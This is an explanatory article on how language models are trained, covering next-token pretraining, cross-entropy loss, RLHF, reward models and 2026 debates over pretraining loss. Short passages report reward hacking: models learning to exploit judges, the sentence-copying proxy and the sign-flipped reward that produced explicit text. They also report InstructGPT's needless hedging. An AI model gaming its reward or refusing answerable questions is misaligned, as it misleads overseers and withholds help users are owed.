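# Self-supervised pretraining and reinforcement learning from human feedback: how human values and blind spots enter language models

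## Three sources of a training signal, and how language models combine them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and it is the core of chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Its behavior is learned through training rather than being written by hand. Developers start with a network whose parameters, billions of internal numbers, are random. They run it on examples, score its output, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the score. After enough repetitions, the network does well at whatever the score measures. The training signal is the information used to determine that score, and it can come from three sources.

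In supervised learning, the training signal comes from people, who label the data. For example, a person marks each photograph in a collection "cat" or "dog", and training pushes the network's guesses toward those labels. This works well, but every label takes somebody's time.

Self-supervised learning takes its targets from the data itself. If the last word of a sentence is hidden, that word is the right answer for the model to predict. People wrote the sentence, but not to teach a machine, and nobody has to label it afterward.

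In reinforcement learning, the learner has no right answer to copy. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts toward the behavior that brought higher numbers. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the word to the study of animal conditioning. Most of the field's successes before ChatGPT came from games and the control of machines, where success can be measured by, for example, whether the program won or how much energy a motor used. No such formula exists for whether a reply is kind and accurate, so developers turned to human judgment for the reward.

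### Tokens and policies

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, starts from the same definition: a language model "assigns probabilities to text". The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

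P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To write something, the computer draws a next token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a learner chooses its actions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) explains that a language model is already a policy. If the opening tokens are fixed as a prompt x and the model generates the rest as an answer y, the probabilities π(y | x) describe how the model acts when given x. Reinforcement learning therefore requires no change to the network's structure, only a numerical score for how good y was.

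### One request, four stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" as a typical request from OpenAI's customers. The paper's model, InstructGPT, was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

Pretraining comes first. The model's parameters start out random and are adjusted until the model is good at predicting the next token in a very large body of text. The training signal is the text itself, so it comes from the millions of people who wrote that text for other reasons. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given the career request, it might list five ideas, or it might produce six more requests of the same sort, as a web page of writing prompts would. Ouyang and colleagues call the pretraining objective "misaligned" because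 predicting a web page is a different task from helping a user.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example answers. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write good responses to prompts. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the training signal now comes from the contractors' demonstrations, which teach it to respond to prompts with answers.

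*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons, which still hold, for doing more than paying for additional demonstrations. Imitation training does not distinguish serious errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce every demonstration, including the poor ones.

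So in the next stage, people judge answers written by models. InstructGPT's raters ranked several such answers for each of some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score. The language model then wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The raters again supplied the signal, but indirectly, because this last step used only the reward model's predictions of their judgments.

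InstructGPT's training ended at that point. Later models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, for example by comparing it with a math problem's known solution or by running code against tests. This stage changes the model's skill at tasks of that kind, and the signal comes from the checker and from whoever wrote the tasks and the checks. The career request isn't used here because no program can tell whether five ideas are good. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, date the full sequence, as a published recipe, to 2024 and open models such as Llama 3 and Tülu 3. Those recipes mostly replaced the reward model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves.

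### In what sense the result is a hybrid

All of these stages train the same parameters, so each stage starts from habits that earlier ones formed. RLHF itself also combines different kinds of training. The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it carries over what that model learned in pretraining. Developers then train it on human choices by ordinary supervised learning before using its score as a reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that their system used human data only in that supervised step.

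OpenAI also combined training signals within a single stage. InstructGPT's scores on some standard language tests fell during reinforcement learning, so Ouyang and colleagues added updates that raised the probability of pretraining text. This recovered much of the loss without lowering the raters' opinion of the answers.

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) divides the stages by how the model learns. It groups SFT with pretraining, since both fit the model to a fixed body of text from outside, and sets reinforcement learning apart because there the model learns from its own output. Grouped by source, SFT would instead belong with human labels. A model that imitates has only the examples to draw on, while one that learns from rewards can arrive at answers nobody wrote or thought of. It can also learn to exploit weaknesses in the judge.

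### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Modern RLHF began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a way to train behavior that a person can recognize but cannot demonstrate or write a formula for. People watched pairs of one-to-two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose which looked better. A network fitted to those choices then supplied the reward. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The best-known result was a one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

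Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language two years later, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. 5,000 comparisons were enough to train the model to continue a story in a cheerful or vivid style, and raters preferred the result to the original model's writing more than 85% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries, where, after 60,000 comparisons, the models had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source.

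An accident in that project shows that the procedure follows the reward signal even when the signal is wrong. A coding error flipped the sign of the reward, which trained the model toward the lowest ratings. Because the error also flipped the sign of the term that penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, the text stayed fluent. Raters had instructions to mark sexually explicit text very low, and overnight the model learned to produce only such text, even from innocent openings.

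Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries in 2020. They used larger models, collected nearly 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and supervised the raters much more closely. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the feedback, beat the human-written reference summary in 61% of comparisons. A model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries did so in 43%. Some of the advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries, but correcting for length reduced it by only about five points.

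In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever customers asked for. Raters preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. On tasks that called for using only the supplied information, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used much the same method. A year later, Lambert and colleagues described both ChatGPT and Claude as "heavily dependent on human labeled data".

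### The stages in late 2026

The outline is the same, but the proportions have changed a great deal. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a December lecture, Lambert (2026) describes three broad stages: pretraining, a middle stage that combines high-quality text with worked examples of reasoning and overlaps with SFT, and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning now uses roughly a million environments, each a task together with the machinery that scores it. The middle stage has blurred the old boundaries so much that Lambert doubts that pure base models still exist. Some developers also train a separate specialist model for each domain and then merge the specialists into one model, which Lambert and Timbers treat as the main novelty of 2026.

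Reinforcement learning was once a light finishing step. Lambert's judgment is that on balance it now uses more computing power than pretraining, and he compares the two for three models:

| Model | Pretraining, million GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, million GPU-hours | Ratio of RL to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 | 0.14 | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | over 1.7 times |
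| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 (estimate) | about 0.44 | about 4 times (estimate) |

A GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip, whether or not the chip is busy. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers, so its share of the arithmetic is smaller than these ratios suggest. Lambert also reproduces estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis for all the computing at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. In these estimates, pretraining falls from 67% of the total at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections.

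The extra computing has made models more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but they scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网, 2026). Pretraining is still improving too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

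Most of the growth in reinforcement learning presumably does not come from human feedback. A million environments is far more than any team of raters could judge by hand, and programs or other models can do much of the scoring. Human standards still enter at this stage. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists being helpful, honest and harmless among the things reinforcement learning teaches, along with science problems and code.

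### What a rater's choice can carry

Raters who prefer one answer to another pass on more than their opinion of what is good. The early experiments include an example of each thing raters can pass on.

Some of what a model learns from human feedback is what the raters value. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and they don't claim that it captures human values in general. Raters with different tastes would have produced a different model without anyone making a mistake.

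Raters also make mistakes. In the 2019 summary experiment, they preferred the sentence-copying model to the human-written reference 96% of the time on Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues thought that raters in a hurry used copying as a stand-in for quality because it was quick to check, and that the model learned this stand-in. Copied sentences are usually true to the source, but the researchers did not think this merit explained such a strong preference. Training and supervising raters can reduce errors of this kind. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters, answered their questions and monitored their work, and the raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

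Some things are also invisible to raters. The standard reward for the simulated robots in the 2017 experiments included a penalty for large torques, which strain the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because torque does not show in a video. They did not measure how hard their robots strained, so this example does not show that removing the penalty caused harm. But even a careful rater who would mind a strained joint could not detect it by comparing two clips.

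These three problems call for different remedies. A dispute over values raises the question of who the raters should be, and misjudgment calls for better training or more time, but neither remedy helps a rater who is looking at the wrong evidence. In practice, the three problems are hard to distinguish. Suppose a rater picks the longer of two answers. They may like thoroughness, they may have mistaken length for accuracy, or they may have been unable to tell that the longer answer cites a source that does not exist. The reward model receives only the preference pair, which is the same in every case.

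## How raw text supplies its own labels

Pretraining needs a right answer for every prediction, and in ordinary writing that answer is the token that comes next. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. In the sentence "Paris is in France", each word can be one token, but tokenizers also split rare words into pieces and make tokens out of punctuation and spaces. Every token has an identifying number, and the model works with those numbers rather than with letters.

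The training software then lines the sequence up against a copy of itself shifted by one place, which gives three small exercises:

| Tokens the model can use | Token to predict |
|---|---|
| Paris | is |
| Paris is | in |
| Paris is in | France |

A passage of L + 1 tokens gives L exercises of this kind, as the machine learning writer Raschka explains. A web page of 1,001 tokens therefore yields 1,000.

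During training, the network predicts the next token at every position in a passage at once. A causal mask stops each position from drawing on anything to its right. Without it, the model could copy "France" from "Paris is in France" instead of predicting it. Each prediction uses the real preceding text, even where the model predicted something else. If it predicted "the" after "Paris is", the next prediction still starts from "Paris is in". Writing an answer is slower because the later tokens don't exist yet, so the model has to produce them one by one.

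Text can also supply labels when some of its words are blanked out, as in the training of Google's BERT, a 2018 language model. Stack Overflow's *How self-supervised learning revolutionized natural language processing and gen AI* describes blanking out about 10% of the tokens (BERT used 15%) and training the model to restore them. To fill the blank in "Paris ___ in France", the model can use the words on both sides. This helps when the goal is to represent the meaning of a finished sentence, as in a search engine. BERT was also trained to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source text, which again supplied the answer.

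Filling blanks has two disadvantages for a chatbot compared with next-token prediction. Only the blanks produce a training signal, so one pass over a text gives far fewer examples. A model that relies on the words after a gap is also badly suited to writing, because those words don't exist yet. ChatGPT and similar chatbots use next-token prediction, which gives the probability of each possible next token from the text so far, as writing requires.

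### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

At each position the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Vocabularies run to 100,000 tokens or more. A function called softmax turns the scores s into probabilities that add up to 1:

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Training needs a single number for how good these probabilities were. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

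loss = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of predicted tokens, and the logarithm is the natural one. Suppose the model gave "is" a probability of 0.5, "in" 0.1 and "France" 0.8. Then

loss = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.1 + ln 0.8) / 3 = (0.693 + 2.303 + 0.223) / 3 ≈ 1.073

Most of the loss comes from "in", the token to which the model gave a low probability. A probability of 0.01 would have produced a loss of 4.605 for that token. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that all but rules out the actual next token incurs a very large loss.

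Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 2.92. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.92 equally likely tokens. The loss is therefore also called log-perplexity.

The gradient of this loss gives the direction in which to adjust the scores. Training pushes the true token's score up by 1 minus its probability and every other token's score down by that token's own probability. Before averaging, which divides everything by three, "is" gets an upward push of 0.5, "in" gets 0.9 and "France" gets 0.2.

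Suppose only three tokens could follow "Paris is", and the model gave "in" a probability of 0.1, "the" 0.6 and "a" 0.3. If each score moved by the full size of its push, before the averaging, the probabilities would become roughly 0.31, 0.41 and 0.28. Most of the probability gained by "in", the true token, comes from "the", the strongest wrong guess.

In real training, the scores change indirectly, through the network's parameters. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and the software then changes all of them by a tiny amount. The same parameters produce the model's predictions for every other sentence, so one example changes the prediction after "Paris is" only slightly and also slightly changes a great many others.

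Examples with different next words also push against each other. Suppose "Paris is in" occurs five times in the training text, followed four times by "France" and once by "Texas", which has a town called Paris. If the model gives "France" a probability of 0.8 and "Texas" 0.2, each "France" example pushes the score of "France" up by 0.2, and the "Texas" example pushes it down by 0.8. The four upward pushes total 0.8, so they cancel the downward one and the probabilities stay where they are. Pretraining pulls the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the text. Even at this balance, the loss on the last word averages 0.50 rather than zero, because those three words don't determine which Paris the writer meant.

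### What good prediction requires

To beat those frequencies, a network has to use more of the context. If the paragraph has already mentioned Dallas, "Texas" is much more likely than one in five, and a network that uses this connection will have a lower loss than one that does not. Pretraining reinforces any use of the context that improves the prediction.

Predicting what comes next in a text sometimes requires grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a plural verb is more likely than a singular one, although the nearest noun is singular. Other predictions require facts, such as where Paris is, or a calculation, as when a worked solution reaches "17 × 23 =".

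Many next words depend on the writer. In a forum argument, the next reply depends on which participant is typing, how annoyed they are, what they know and what they want the others to accept. If a post begins "I had a cold, so I asked my doctor for", a very likely next word is "antibiotics", although antibiotics do nothing against a cold. Predicting that word requires some representation of a common mistake, while predicting a medical textbook requires the correct fact. A model trained on both kinds of text has to keep the two apart and work out which applies.

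This argument is about what lowers the loss and doesn't establish how any particular network does it. "Paris is in France" is common enough for a model to memorize as a string of words. That model would get the same loss on the sentence as one with a usable map of Europe. The two would differ only on text that neither had seen, which is why researchers measure loss on held-out data (text kept out of training).

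Next-token prediction provides no labels for factual correctness, helpfulness or following instructions, as Raschka points out. A true sentence gets a high probability only where people tend to write it. Given the first half of a web page arguing that the moon landings were faked, a base model will probably extend the argument. If the first five answers in a quiz are wrong, its best prediction for the sixth is another wrong answer, even if it has learned the right one. The same model will produce mostly accurate sentences after the opening of an encyclopedia article.

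Helpfulness is similar, because after the career request a base model gives some probability to a list of useful ideas and some to a page of further requests. People who work with base models get around this by writing a prompt that looks like the start of the document they want and stops just before the reply. Supervised fine-tuning makes the useful continuation the default. It uses the same cross-entropy formula, though developers often apply it only to the tokens in the assistant's answers. In both stages, the choice of text determines which continuations the model learns to favor, and the model also absorbs the writers' values from that text.

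### OpenAI's record of prediction error

Companies rarely publish how well their base models predict text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released figures for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The test set was fixed, held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the most recent models. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) defines this unit as the average negative natural logarithm per token, the same quantity as in the Paris example. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 37% for the correct next token, 0.91 to 40%, and 0.8 to 45%.

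Most of the improvement is recent. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss despite being nearly three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Loss then began to fall faster. Cotra and Denain, who work at the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, which gives their sevenfold figure. Going from 0.9 to 0.8 would have taken four and a half years at the old rate, but takes about eight months at the new one.

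Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, relays several cautions from METR about the number seven. The acceleration ranges from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend. Two indices that combine many capability tests, one from the research group Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break at the same date. This is odd, because METR would expect better prediction to accompany at least some aspects of intelligence.

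Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a December 5 research note, which received less review than METR's full reports. Models also differ in how much they gain from using more output tokens to reason before they answer. Improvement in this ability can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's models gained mostly from longer reasoning in some years and mostly from better prediction in others, the capability indices could rise steadily throughout.

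A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that the break coincides with a model, code-named Spud, that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research arriving at once. gw doesn't claim to know this is right, but calls it the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out. On this account the drop is real, but some of it comes from clearing a backlog, which OpenAI can do only once. thezvi leans more toward expecting the acceleration to continue.

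Anthropic's figures partly support gw's reading. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on December 4, and Techkoll reports that METR, in its updated analysis, found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. A long flat stretch before the break makes any recovery look steeper. The two companies test on different data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared, not the levels.

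The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and thezvi passes on a worry that the figures may not correct for this. Suppose an old tokenizer splits "chocolate" into two tokens, and a model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second a probability of 1. The average loss is 0.35 per token. If a new tokenizer treats the word as one token, with probability 0.5, the loss per token doubles to 0.69 even though the prediction is just as good. An uncorrected switch to longer tokens would therefore make GPT-4o and its successors look worse relative to GPT-4 than they were, which would explain part of the flat stretch. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

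The philosopher Toby Ord suspects more generally that the shape of the curve is an artifact. thezvi doubts this but concedes it's possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small.

OpenAI's test is also all code, from one company. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) object to reporting one perplexity figure for a large body of held-out text, because such text mixes domains and the average conceals how the model does on each. Their benchmark measures 546 domains separately. OpenAI's test instead covers one narrow kind of text, so it gives little direct evidence of how well the models predict a medical conversation or a quarrel. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the things developers adjust in pretraining. Raising that share could improve the score on OpenAI's test more than it improved the model in general.

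These objections don't eliminate the fall, but they make it hard to infer from it how much more capable the models have become or how long the new rate will last.

### Does later training only harness what pretraining created?

Pachocki published the record to support his broader view that modern AI's seemingly separate techniques for separate abilities are "mostly *harnessing* the intelligence coming from a much simpler and less interpretable process". That process is training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data.

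The equivalence between prediction and compression comes from information theory. Giving likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones makes a file smaller, and the ideal code length for a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits. With the model from the Paris example, "is", "in" and "France" need 1, 3.3 and 0.3 bits, about 4.6 in total. Better predictions shorten the file, so lowering the loss is the same as improving the compression.

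*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning research produced its first convincing results in mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. It similarly describes the training of reasoning models as "unlocking" the ability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought. In Raschka's similar account, pretraining supplies the knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

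How reinforcement learning works gives us good reason to believe some version of this. It makes rewarded answers more likely, so the model must sometimes produce a rewardable answer before there is anything to reinforce. A network with random parameters writes gibberish, in which raters would never find a good career suggestion. Pretraining makes useful answers likely enough for raters to find and reward. If Pachocki is right, human feedback mostly selects among things a base model can already do and adds comparatively little that is new.

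But loss is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. Kaplan values it as a research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the combined measure of capability that separated GPT-4o from o3. GPT-4o and o3 also had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, and o1, at about 0.904, scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 scored below both o1 and o3 despite a far lower loss of 0.876.

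The disagreement matters in practice because Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits based partly on loss. They would commit not to pass each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached some milestone. According to oaoage, Kaplan replies that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, and that a company could manipulate it by changing how it arranges its training or formats the test. A cap on loss might also shift development toward reinforcement learning, where it could be more dangerous.

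Pachocki could answer that o3's extra ability was latent in the base model and that reinforcement learning only brought it out. The published figures can't rule that out, but they show that two models with the same loss can perform very differently. So even if pretraining creates the ability, pretraining loss does not show how much of it later training will bring out. A cleaner test would put base models with different losses through identical reinforcement learning and compare the results. The models in Kaplan's comparison differ in their later training, and some also differ in their pretraining.

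## How human comparisons become a reward model

Raters are too slow to judge every answer a model writes during training. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours of raters' time to collect about 65,000 comparisons, but their reinforcement learning needed scores for a million summaries. A reward model supplies these scores by predicting which answers the raters would have preferred.

### Collecting the judgments

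The first step is to collect prompts. Raters wrote the earliest ones for InstructGPT because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. Customers trying out OpenAI's models on its website later supplied most of the prompts used to train the reward model (26,584 of 33,207). The mix of prompts limits what a reward model can learn. About 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, and two thirds of the Reddit posts in the summarization project were about relationships.

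Next, models write the answers. Lambert's *Preference Data* recommends taking them from the family of models being trained, since each family has its own writing habits and the reward model will have to score that family's answers. Most of InstructGPT's answers came from its own supervised fine-tuned versions. Public data sets often use a wider mix of models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker Nvidia, used 17 models and always paired answers from two different ones.

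The choice of which two answers to compare also matters. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tried several rules for choosing pairs, using a language model in place of human raters. Training on randomly chosen pairs raised a model's average score on four standard tests by 0.046, from 0.506, while training on pairs chosen by one of the other rules raised it by 0.111.

Raters then need instructions. OpenAI asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and for borderline cases it told raters to ask "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". It had raters put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

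Instructions to raters can have side effects. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this kind of hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

The interface also affects what a rater notices. In the summarization project, raters wrote down how they understood each summary before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would have missed. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. InstructGPT's raters gave each answer a score from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked all the answers to the prompt, with ties allowed.

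Chatbots and other products collect simpler feedback from their users, such as a thumbs-up on one answer or a choice between two. Raters hired for training often use a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but Lambert notes that developers commonly keep only which answer won. The weaker grades are less reliable, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) left "slightly better" judgments out of its tests because people were inconsistent about them when asked again. These judgments may still be worth training on. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence choices helped their reward model less than confident ones, but that including them was better than dropping them.

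### Why raters compare answers

A developer could instead try to write the reward as a formula. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. The formula would have to compute the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula would probably reward behavior that nobody wanted.

Summarization already had a formula of this kind, ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation. On summaries from models trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, the level expected by chance.

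People could instead score each answer, but a strict rater's 5 may mean the same as a generous rater's 7. When one person compares two answers, their strictness applies to both and cancels out. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to provide than scores in some domains and just as useful for learning.

Even the strength of a preference depends on who the rater is. Two companies supplied the raters for HelpSteer3-Preference. Raters from one mostly called an answer "better", while those from the other clustered around "slightly better" and ties. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, though the second group also worked on different and perhaps easier prompts. Recording only the winner removes this problem but discards information about how much better the winner was.

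Both answers in a comparison may be wrong, in which case the rater picks the less bad one. Lambert points out that a model can still learn from that choice.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends on the two scores:

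P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The formula is the softmax from pretraining, applied to two answers instead of the whole vocabulary. Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

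The training loss for a preference pair is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is again cross-entropy. Each example pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, both by 1 minus the probability the model assigned to that choice. If that probability was already high, the scores barely change.

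Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B, and let d be the difference in scores. The average loss is

−0.7 · log σ(d) − 0.3 · log(1 − σ(d))

The loss is lowest, at 0.611, where σ(d) = 0.7, so d = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. It is 0.693 when the scores are equal and 0.727 when d = 2. Too much confidence in A is therefore worse in this case than no preference, because it greatly increases the loss for the 30% who chose B.

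If every rater chose A, the loss would keep falling as d grew, so no finite difference would minimize it. The formula also implies that raters almost never make mistakes when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues thought that people make some errors however obvious the choice, so they assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which limits any predicted probability to 95%. Under that assumption, the same 70% majority would give a difference of about 0.96, so the score depends partly on how error-prone the developer thinks the raters are.

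### What the scores leave undetermined

The comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the example as well as scores of 100.85 and 100, so developers must choose a zero point. OpenAI shifted its scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, and later did the same with the demonstrations written by InstructGPT's raters. A positive score means that an answer scored above that average, but it may not be good.

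Scores are even harder to compare between prompts. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every answer about careers would leave the loss unchanged. If a career answer scores 3 and a recipe scores 1, the comparisons alone provide no evidence that the career answer is better.

Standard Bradley-Terry training also leaves out the reasons for each choice, so the reward model can learn them only from patterns across many pairs. If the preferred answers tend to be both accurate and well organized, the loss doesn't determine how much of the score should come from each quality. Some projects do collect reasons. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had raters explain each choice between two long research reports in one to three sentences, but used the explanations only to check the raters' work.

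### Building the reward model

A reward model starts as a language model, usually one that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. Developers replace its final layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that outputs a single number. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this number usually comes from the last token. The causal mask makes this the only position where the network can draw on the entire answer.

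The new layer starts with random parameters, and training on preference pairs then adjusts the network. The reward model inherits the starting model's knowledge and some of its values. Stiennon and colleagues found that the initial parameters and the order of the data also affected the result, so they trained each reward model with three to ten random starts and kept the best.

For InstructGPT, a rater who ranked nine answers to a prompt produced 36 pairs, with each answer appearing in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together, which also saved computing because the model had to process each answer only once.

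OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. The smaller reward model needed much less compute, and training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

### Testing it on new choices

The basic test of a reward model is how often it gives the higher score to the answer a rater chose, using pairs kept out of training. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had trained on. So most of what they had learned carried over to other raters, at least those hired in the same way.

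Disagreement among raters limits how high these figures can be, and raters agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. If raters split 70 to 30 on a pair, a perfect reward model would pick the majority's choice and match a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time. A second random rater would match the first only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A reward model can therefore agree with raters as often as they agree with each other and still be a worse judge than a careful person.

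More targeted tests show what affects the reward model's score. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it described the wrong person as doing something, and their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. They also had raters make small edits that improved summaries. When the edit made the summary shorter, a separate group of people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model was more biased toward longer summaries than the people were.

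Public benchmarks let researchers compare reward models from different developers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five areas, the reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The sixth area has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favoring one right answer over another.

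The best model in the 2025 results averaged 84.1%. It did worst, at 66.3%, on precise instructions such as answering without the letter u.

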